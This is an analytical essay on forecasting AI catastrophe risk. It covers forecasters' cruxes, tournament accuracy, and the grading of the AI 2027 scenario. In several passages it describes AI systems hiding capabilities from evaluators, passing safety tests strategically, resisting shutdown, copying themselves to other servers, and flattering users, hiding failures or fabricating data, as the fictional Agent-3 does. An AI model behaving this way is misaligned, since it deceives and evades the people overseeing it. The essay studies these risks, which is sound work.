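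The expected narrowing depends on whose probability is used. By conservation of expected evidence, Yael cannot expect to become less worried on average. At Yael's own probability of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. At Blake's 15% it is 20.9, because Blake thinks Yael is more likely to be reassured than Yael does. It is sensible to look for this kind of disagreement, since a fair test needs two people who expect different results and at least one who will react. But Blake will hardly react, as the evaluators' answer could make a difference of eleven points to Yael's estimate and only about two hundredths of a point to Blake's.

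If the evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart, and they will move closer only if the evaluators find nothing. The gap between the group medians would narrow either way, but more if the evaluators found nothing. The median concerned participant's forecast would stay at 25% after a positive finding and drop to 22.78% without one. The median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold after a positive finding, from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic thought such a finding only 1% likely.

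People who expect a dangerous AI to hide its capabilities should treat a lack of warning signs by 2030 as weaker evidence against catastrophe than these participants did, because hidden capabilities would explain part of that lack. The same problem arises with safety tests that a strategic AI would always pass.

Concerned participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would show. One would add ten points to the risk because the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Another would be slightly less worried, reasoning that evaluators good enough to discover such behaviour by 2030 must be doing their job well. A third expected better policy to lower the risk and shorter timelines to raise it, and couldn't say which effect would be larger. James, a sceptic, noted that the models might only barely have the three abilities, that the wording didn't require them to use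 those abilities outside a test or to hurt anybody, and that a positive finding would probably make people work harder on safeguards. These objections are fair, and a question that allowed for them would cover what the models did, how well they did it, and how easily people stopped them.

Pairs also vary widely around the middle one. For Flint, a sceptic with a forecast of 1.1%, and Riley, a concerned participant with a forecast of 30%, resolving the question should remove about 23% of the disagreement, because Flint gave the finding a 1% chance and Riley gave it 55%. For many other pairs it would do nothing, and a few should expect to end up further apart.

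### Four papers that would change nothing

The institute asked whether, by 2030, at least four peer-reviewed papers would show AI models in different domains independently displaying instrumental convergence, which puts link 5 in a form that a laboratory can study. The median forecast was 65% in the concerned group and 14% in the sceptical group, one of the wider differences in the study. Yet the question's median value was zero in both groups, so at least half of each group would keep exactly the same estimate of the risk whatever the answer.

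Two people can therefore disagree strongly about whether an event will happen and agree that the outcome would give neither of them a reason to reconsider the risk of extinction.

Participants spent only ten minutes on this question, but some left short explanations. Ume, from the concerned group, thought such a demonstration wasn't very difficult to produce. If so, the papers would appear whether or not AI was dangerous, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. Gus, a sceptic, had already reviewed one paper that claimed to show instrumental convergence and expected more. Gus thought that such papers, convincing or not, meant only that people wouldn't trust AI to act independently. Wesley, also concerned, asked who would decide what counted as a demonstration, and said that any forecast depended so heavily on the answer that it was essentially meaningless. Rewriting the question could resolve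 Wesley's objection, but not the other two.

A related question was whether at least 40% of a hypothetical panel of 100 evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complex-systems researchers would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue goals such as self-preservation. The concerned group put the probability at 50% and the sceptics at 30%. Again, the question had no informational value for the median member of either group.

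Both groups still treated instrumental convergence as important to the risk, and two questions close to it did better. One was the question about evaluators. The other asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI that had cost at least $10 million after it sought power, for example by taking over a bank account, hacking or resisting attempts to curtail it. That was the sceptics' fourth-best question about 2030. Both questions concern the most advanced or most expensive systems, and a judgement or action where a mistake would have consequences for somebody, whereas four papers could describe small models in toy environments.

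Yudkowsky and Soares's list of misbehaviour by AI models has the same weakness as the four papers. A few of its items come from scenarios that researchers built to see whether a model would protect itself. Even among people who already feared AI, the typical participant had said in 2023 that peer-reviewed examples of such behaviour would not make them more afraid. The list can still have some value, since a particular experiment can be more surprising than the existence of four papers. But anyone who offers a demonstration as evidence has to show that it would have been unlikely if the theory were false.

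### Whose change of mind would count

For both groups, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would have changed their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the probability of AI extinction at 5% or more, up from about 0.4% in 2022. If so, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers would say that they had halved their estimates. The five were Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda, four of whom had taken part in the debates of 2021. The median concerned participant thought this 20% likely and would lower their own estimate to 6% if it happened.

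Participants put little trust in the views of people on the other side. Superforecasters' views carried some weight with the concerned group, at 0.43% of the maximum, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their estimates at all. Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, and that if they weren't convincing now, there was little reason to follow them later. Riley, a concerned participant, would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. The pair's combined forecast is that the researchers probably won't become less worried, so the institute calculated that the two should expect to disagree about 10% more once they have the answer. For the typical pair, this question increased expected disagreement more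 than any other.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants simply wanted to follow their friends. They think participants more likely assumed that if people they trusted changed their minds by 2030, something surprising must have happened that would persuade them as well. That is a reasonable way to use other people's judgement, but the question is almost useless as a test of a theory, because the concerned group expected that something might well reassure Christiano and Ngo and nobody has described what it would be.

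Relying on it could also leave good evidence unused for a long time, if each group waits for its own experts to change their minds and those experts wait for each other. A better crux would be whatever one of the five researchers says would halve their estimate.

### Why 2030 settled so little

Seven years may be too few to change forecasters' minds about a question that runs to 2100. This explanation fits the sceptics better than the concerned group. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. Sceptics could learn little from almost any event before 2030 about something they expect centuries later. But for someone who expects it in 2045, 2030 is about a third of the way there, and a true theory's predictions should have begun to differ from its rivals' by then.

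The forecasts for later centuries support this reading. The institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. Over the next thousand years the medians were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, but before 2100 they were 35% and 7.6%. Both groups also put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. So they broadly agreed on link 1 under that definition, but disagreed about the consequences. The concerned group's median for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to deploy powerful AI widely. Many also saw no good reason why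 an AI would want to kill everybody.

Rosenberg and colleagues also point to an arithmetical limit. Somebody at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Large updates by the sceptics therefore have to be rare, but a question can still be a good crux. If a sceptic at 0.1% gives some event a 1% chance, and would go to 9% if it happened and to about 0.01% if it didn't, the question would be worth nearly half of the maximum. If the same sceptic would go only to 1%, as the median sceptic would after the evaluators' finding, it would be worth about 2%. The sceptics' low starting point is less of an obstacle than how little they would move if something alarming happened. Even if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic would go only to 1.3%.

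Better wording would help somewhat. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that some questions may have done badly because of their wording and not because the subject was unimportant. The four papers are a clear example, and so is the question about a solution to alignment, which a panel chosen by the concerned group would have decided. The median sceptic and the median concerned participant both gave it a 5% chance, but the sceptic would have ignored the result. Still, participants had eight weeks, and the institute asked them directly for strong cruxes and explained how it would score them. If an excellent question had been easy to write, one of the 250 ideas would probably have come closer.

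Differences in how people imagined the same outcome may matter more. Alex Lawsen, who commented on the study, suggested that a question such as whether an AI will resist being shut down brings different events to different people's minds. A worried reader may picture an AI that defies powerful governments, while a relaxed one may picture a program that meets the criteria on a technicality. They would then report different updates even though they might react identically to any particular event, and the study would understate how much they could agree. Describing the event in more detail would reduce the problem, but no wording would remove it entirely, because people still have to guess what else would be true if the event happened. For instance, someone might be more worried after a government passes strict AI rules, without thinking that the rules do harm, because governments may pass them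 only when AI has become alarming.

Nobody gave forecasts for several events together either. Suppose Alice could learn the answers to five questions, each as good as her question about replication. If the answers were independent once she knew whether a catastrophe was coming, five yeses would take her from 20% to about 70%, and five noes would take her to about 5%. Such extremes would be unusual, and the five answers together would be worth at most about 10% as much as learning for certain whether a catastrophe was coming. In practice the events are correlated. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that evaluators are more likely to find power-seeking in a world where AI can also write and release new AI autonomously, so the second alarming answer would add less than the first. But some events could matter more in combination. For example, an AI that both disobeys people and can copy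 itself to other servers is more worrying than an AI with only one of these traits.

The institute's Conditional Trees project addresses part of this gap. It uses AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities, in which the forecasts at each branch depend on earlier events, and it aims to make the tree as informative as possible about AI risk. In principle, the tree could show whether a finding about replication matters more once AI has also started to improve itself. The adversarial collaboration took some candidate cruxes from the same project, but the two have different aims. A tree that is very informative to AI experts need not bring a sceptic any closer to their views, as the question about the five alignment researchers shows.

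Part of the disagreement came from general habits of reasoning rather than views about AI. Teshi, a concerned participant, said that sceptics tended to list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply their probabilities, and get a low probability of extinction. People on Teshi's side listed the things that must all go right for humanity to survive and got a low probability of survival. Each calculation is valid if its list is right and each probability takes the earlier steps into account, so the choice of list strongly affects the result before anyone considers evidence about AI. Sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while concerned participants distrusted comparisons with earlier technologies. An event in 2030 could count against one of these habits, but a person who has relied on it for decades is unlikely to drop it over one result.

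Participants also may not have known how they would react. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the question about AI killing growing numbers of people, their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe after such events was 37%. When they spent an hour on a version of it, the median was 17%, which was lower than most of their starting estimates. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. The group had also said that most new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the study because politicians had begun to pay attention. The VOI figures depend on such self-predictions, so a question that scored zero in 2023 might still change people's estimates if the event happens.

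Most of the questions run until 2030, when the institute will be able to check which group's near-term forecasts were more accurate. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much weight that result should carry. If either the sceptics or the concerned group turn out to be mostly right about the AI of 2030, it isn't obvious how far to trust their estimates for 2100.

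## Short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates in a forecasting tournament

If the most accurate short-run forecasters also tended to agree about 2100, that would be a reason to trust their view of it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, suggested checking whether good calibration over periods of up to five years goes with good calibration over longer ones. (Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen.) In a survey the agenda drew on, specialists rated forecast validation as both the most important problem on the list and the most feasible to study.

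The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from which the institute later recruited its sceptics, made a partial test possible. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some questions were due to resolve within a few years and others not until 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and then joined a mixed group and forecast again. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

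In the original report, the median domain expert (on AI questions, a participant who specialises in AI) gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%. On those figures, only about one part in 3,800 of the risk they saw this century falls before 2030. Humanity's survival until then will therefore provide almost no evidence about which group was right, so any early test has to use other questions.

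### What happened on the AI questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published an analysis of them that September, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

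| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For someone who had trusted the two groups equally, the four results give odds between about 2.8 to 1 and 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, probably nearer the lower figure. The higher figure comes from multiplying the four likelihood ratios, which assumes that the results are independent. They are far from independent, because language models improved faster than most people expected, which raised all four scores together, and because three of the four tests involve mathematics or examination questions. The lower figure treats the four results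 as a single observation of typical strength.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress and were further off than any other group in the comparison. In the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' were still too low. The review recommends tracking which kinds of forecaster do best on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and using the results to decide how much weight to give their longer-range forecasts.

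### Why the experts' lead disappeared

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most accurate group of participants scored 0.18 standard deviations above the least accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

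The climate questions help explain how the experts lost their lead. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which gave them smaller errors on AI but larger ones on climate technology.

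The AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people, though, so equal accuracy overall does not mean that AI specialists knew no more about AI than superforecasters did. But the AI specialists may also have been lucky, if specialists expect their own field to move quickly and AI happened to be the field that did.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but not that it beat the trend rule. Scoring well on these questions therefore depended a lot on not expecting much to happen. That habit is useful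 in most years, but it isn't clear that it helps in judging a theory about an unprecedented event.

### The missing correlation

The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Participants' accuracy about actual events has so far shown no relationship to their estimates of AI catastrophe, so the superforecasters' record doesn't support doubts about the catastrophe theory, and people who fear AI can't claim that the better forecasters agree with them either. An early indicator seemed to favor the doubters. Before many questions had resolved, the institute scored participants partly on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, and those who did best at this gave the lowest probabilities of AI catastrophe. But predicting what other people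 think is a different skill from predicting what will happen.

A correlation near zero could still hide a moderate relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 in either direction before it counts as significant by the usual standard. A score based on 38 questions also reflects a good deal of luck, and luck makes any real relationship look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

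If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in measured short-run accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry will show up as 0.15, which could easily have gone undetected in the tournament. So the result is good evidence against a strong link between forecasting skill and views about 2100, but a weaker link could still exist.

Accuracy on AI questions alone would be a better measure, because questions such as the price of hydrogen have little bearing on whether AI will kill everyone. The institute's summary reports the groups' AI forecasts separately but doesn't report how accuracy on them correlates with concern about extinction. Across all participants that correlation might well be positive, because the AI specialists both did better on the benchmarks and were more worried about extinction. But it would rest on a handful of results that moved together. It would also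 be hard to interpret, because being right about benchmarks mainly supports a person's view of link 1, the claim that very capable AI is coming.

The superforecasters' other answers show roughly how much link 1 mattered to them. When asked to assume that AI as capable as people, or AI that transforms the economy, would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. Quadrupling 0.38% gives about 1.5%. A few test scores don't justify certainty that such AI will arrive by 2070, but even a superforecaster who drew that conclusion from the benchmarks would end up at roughly half the AI specialists' estimate and far below the 90% that MIRI's leaders give.

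The rest of the disagreement is about links 3 to 6, which concern AI's goals and whether people could stop it. None of the 38 questions tested those links. The questions covered AI progress and other topics such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone and someone who expects it to cure cancer could have given the same answers to all the AI questions and received the same scores.

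Forecasters with strong short-run records disagree about the long-run risk from AI. Samotsvety, a small group known for its success in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier AI catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because an AI could take over without killing that many people, but this difference is unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap.

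### Forecasts over 25 years and longer

Evidence about long-range forecasting is scarce. Open Philanthropy notes that past forecasts were often too imprecise to score, and that the data needed to check them may no longer exist. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines a rare set of forecasts that could be checked. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which countries' borders would change.

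The study measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Errors grew the further ahead participants forecast, by 0.005 a year for borders and 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other participants. Specialists in borders were no more accurate than other participants, averaging 0.097 compared with 0.092.

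Accuracy also fell faster on the topic where specialists had no advantage in short-run forecasts. This somewhat supports using short-run results to choose between long-run forecasters, provided both kinds of forecast concern the same subject. For AI, the specialists' better benchmark forecasts would be a modest reason to prefer their view of when very capable AI will arrive.

The study is weak evidence for any stronger claim. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they answered in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to round most small risks to zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that rarely change, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they describe the period as placid. AI changes much faster than national borders, so forecasts about it may lose accuracy sooner.

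The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat, which is closer to the problem of forecasting extinction:

| Nuclear use within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used one by 2022, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups had given almost the same answers for the periods that are still open, so knowing who has done better so far does not help anyone choose between forecasts for 2097. In the tournament, the long-run answers differ widely but are not correlated with short-run accuracy, so accuracy does not help anyone choose between them either.

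A single catastrophe can also reverse forecasters' rankings, because those who give it a lower probability score better every year until it happens. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have had the worse scores, 0.85 against 0.73.

Participants who thought nuclear deterrence was inherently fragile gave much higher probabilities of nuclear war within a century, with a correlation of 0.77. Participants' forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons were almost unrelated to their forecasts of war. People who forecast AI may also base their estimates of extinction risk on a theory of what the technology will do, while agreeing on how fast it will advance.

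### Whether forecasters have changed their minds since

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 wave, which repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Participants answered on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, 8 that of a century, such as electricity, and 9 that of a millennium, such as agriculture.

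Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which closed roughly half of the gap between the groups. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that a group's forecast can shift merely because different people are forecasting. This comparison avoids that problem because it follows the same people. Individually, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

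Superforecasters also no longer expect slower progress than experts. Their median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the panel defines as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, is 2047, and the experts' is 2050. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely, so the superforecasters' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2047. At the end of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance to AGI by 2070. The two figures are hard to compare because the earlier definition required AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as much as that would. The same forecasters gave "advanced AI", under a third definition, a 50% chance by 2060. The panel was not designed as a follow-up of the tournament, so it can't show whether the people who underestimated AI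 in 2022 have since changed their timelines.

Even the revised forecasts may be too cautious. The panel predicted the length of the longest software task, measured in human expert time, that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

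The institute's account of this wave includes no estimates of extinction risk, so it doesn't show whether people who came to expect more from AI also came to fear it more. It does show that higher expectations don't always go with greater fear. The superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's importance by more than the experts had, but nearly 70% of them expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

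More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold distinctive views about extinction. Experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, that would multiply the odds favouring the experts over the superforecasters by 9, while the opposite result would multiply the odds favouring the superforecasters by only about 1.09.

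## AI 2027, a scenario dated closely enough to be graded

The tournament's participants answered each question separately, so they never had to say how one event would lead to the next. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a full sequence of events, with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record; Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI safety researcher; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the others' material as a story. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people before publishing the scenario in April 2025.

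The story moves in steps of several months through 2025 and 2026, then month by month through 2027. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company slightly ahead of its competitors. In the first ending the team wrote, a superintelligence has goals its makers did not intend. They then added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

They did not claim that all of this would happen. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis in detail is still valuable, even if the hypothesis is unlikely.

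Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly predicted that models would reason in text before answering, that companies would spend more computing power on each answer, that the United States would restrict chip exports, and that training runs would cost $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists errors. He expected the export restrictions in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive. These were advance predictions of the kind Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for in 2021, and most of them came true, but they concern what AI can do, what it costs, and how people use and regulate it.

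### From faster research to unintended goals

In the scenario, AI advances quickly because OpenBrain uses AI to do AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with a multiplier. In early 2026 a model called Agent-1 raises it to 1.5, so OpenBrain discovers as much in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress, while the other half comes from more computing power. Agent-1 therefore speeds up overall progress by only about 25%.

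By January 2027 Agent-2 has raised the multiplier to 3. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up thirtyfold. This raises the multiplier only to 4, because extra programming has diminishing returns and other parts of research limit progress. OpenBrain then uses its automated programmers to build training exercises for the skills Agent-3 still lacks, such as judging which experiments are worth running. By the end of the year AI outperforms people at every task.

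*AI 2027*'s account of motives mostly concerns link 4, unintended goals. A model first learns to predict text, and then further training gives it a basic personality and "drives". For example, training favours a drive to understand tasks, because a model that understands its task is more likely to succeed. It also favours a drive to present results in the best possible light. OpenBrain writes a specification of how the model should behave and trains the model to follow it, but cannot look inside the model to check whether the training worked.

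By April 2027 Agent-3 flatters users, hides failures and sometimes makes up data. Training for honesty makes these incidents rarer, which could mean that Agent-3 has become either more honest or better at lying. At this stage it tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain rather than what is good, but it is not plotting against the company.

### The grades

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which their organisation, AI Futures Project, published in February 2026. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, giving equal weight to each category of prediction. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which Lifland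 and Kokotajlo thought less informative than direct signs of capability.

One prediction was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The graders found that it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, reported 80% for the same model in August and 82% for a newer one in late September, and called the forecast remarkably close. The scores probably differ because companies often publish a second, higher score for runs that use extra computing power.

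The scenario's financial predictions had mixed results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted for its leading company. On METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

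Forecasters who grade themselves have an incentive to be generous, but Lifland and Kokotajlo reported a clear shortfall, published a spreadsheet of their estimates, and were stricter about SWE-bench than the outsider. Their choice of which predictions to include still affects the result. In August 2026, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at roughly 70–90%, up from 65%, but by then they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one about SWE-bench, and some predictions about computing power. The rise is therefore only partly evidence that AI sped up.

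The graders said their biggest error was in predicting a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI. In the comments they accepted that perhaps this measure should not count towards the pace, since public attention does not make AI improve faster. They also judged the mid-2026 passage, "China Wakes Up", to be more of a miss. In it the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and directs most new chips to one site, and the graders thought they would probably have heard if that had happened.

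### What a pace of 75% does to a date

The AI Futures Project turns a pace into a new forecast by stretching the time between the scenario's publication and the event:

new date = publication + (scenario date − publication) / pace

Publication was at 2025.25, and full automation of coding comes at about the start of 2027. At a pace of 75%, that gives

2025.25 + 1.75 / 0.75 = 2027.58

or roughly August 2027, a delay of seven months. The delay grows with distance, because each year in the scenario takes sixteen months. Superintelligence, which the scenario places at the end of 2027, moves back by eleven.

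| Pace | Automated coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

Any result between 60% and 90% moves the first milestone by only a year, so the method of averaging the grades has little effect on the near date. A bigger problem is that the formula applies a pace measured in 2025 and 2026 to a period that should work differently. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the first two years largely on straight-line trends. After that, in the scenario, AI begins to accelerate its own development, and they thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the start of this period from late 2027 to mid-2028 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

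The best early evidence about that acceleration is uplift, or how much AI speeds up the people who build it, and the scenario's prediction of uplift scored badly, at 17%. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors attributed this mostly to setting the starting point too high. When the team wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published a randomised trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. By August 2026, estimates of uplift still ranged from METR's 1.04 times to the four times that Anthropic's staff reported in an internal survey.

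Kokotajlo himself estimated coding uplift at 2. He expected the gain, meaning uplift minus one, to double every five months until uplift reached about 20. At that point, a company would sooner fire its programmers than give up its AI. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. That is nine months later than the date from the 75% pace, so the choice of method shifts the forecast by more than the delay he inferred from the grades. He nonetheless thought his methods agreed closely, and became slightly more confident.

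Stretching the dates also lets a slow year postpone the scenario without making it less believable. At 10% of the original pace, automated coding would arrive in late 2042, and the scenario would still lead to the same superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo say they first check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they don't specify what would count as veering off. It would help if they listed such events for the scenario's claims about motives.

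### Predictions about motives

The graded quantities were benchmark scores, time horizons, revenue, valuation, computing power, uplift and, later, public attention. Most of these bear on link 1, and the shape of their curves says something about link 2. Longer time horizons bear on link 3 only if Soares is right that long tasks require something like wanting. But the scenario also makes claims about how AI models behave in 2025 and 2026, and the graders commented on some of them:

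| Claim about models in 2025–2026 | What the graders did |
|---|---|
| Training gives models drives, such as presenting themselves well | Called it already true at publication, and easy |
| Models memorise a written specification and reason about it | The same |
| Nobody can tell whether a model's honesty is deep or shallow | No specific comment |
| The leading model often flatters researchers | No specific comment |
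| In a few rigged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed | No specific comment |
| In real use, no incident is as extreme as those of 2023–2024 | Named Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample |

None of the six received a number. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* complained that the team graded capabilities rigorously while its claims about alignment remained essentially unfalsifiable, and that "aligned" is "a claim, not a measurement". This is a little too harsh, because someone could count how often a model flatters people or hides a failure, and the team could have forecast those rates. But a high rate would hardly distinguish Yudkowsky's theory from the view that developers get what they reward, since both predict flattery from models trained on approval.

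In the last claim in the table, the team predicted that behaviour would improve. The claim covered only incidents that users had not prompted, and the team wasn't sure whether Grok's counted. If it did, the scenario would lose a point because a model behaved worse than expected, even though worse behaviour is not reassuring about link 4. If there had been no incident, the scenario would have gained a point for a year of good behaviour. A grade for the scenario's accuracy therefore can't serve as a grade for the catastrophe theory.

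Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the story. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably escape and copy itself to other servers, but the test doesn't show whether it would want to. When OpenBrain checks Agent-3 in April, the model's behaviour fits three hypotheses: it has absorbed the specification properly, it will act differently when circumstances change, or it is plotting and biding its time. If reality matched every detail up to that point, we would know that AI had become very capable but still not know its goals.

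A good score on pace can raise the probability of danger, but only to a limited extent. Someone might give 30% to the view that AI will advance fast and turn out dangerous, 30% to the view that it will advance fast and turn out safe, and 40% to the view that it will advance slowly and do no great harm. If the observed pace is three times as likely on either fast view as on the slow one, the new probabilities are 41%, 41% and 18%. The dangerous view has gained eleven points, but the gain comes entirely from the slow view. The two fast views remain equally likely, so further results of this kind could never raise the dangerous view above 50%.

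Benchmark results may be weak evidence against longer timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can have longer timelines without expecting lower scores, because they think benchmarks are a poorer guide to real ability. It gives the disagreement between Lifland and Mechanize, Barnett's company, as an example.

One dated forecast in the scenario bears on whether anyone could discover an AI's motives. The team forecast that by April 2027 leading models would do much of their thinking in long lists of numbers that people can't read. If the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, they wrote, misaligned goals will be much easier to notice and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Researchers could check this by testing whether the written reasoning still reveals what a model goes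 on to do. If it does, that would mostly show that people had a better chance of catching bad goals, and they would still have to read the reasoning to learn whether the goals were bad.

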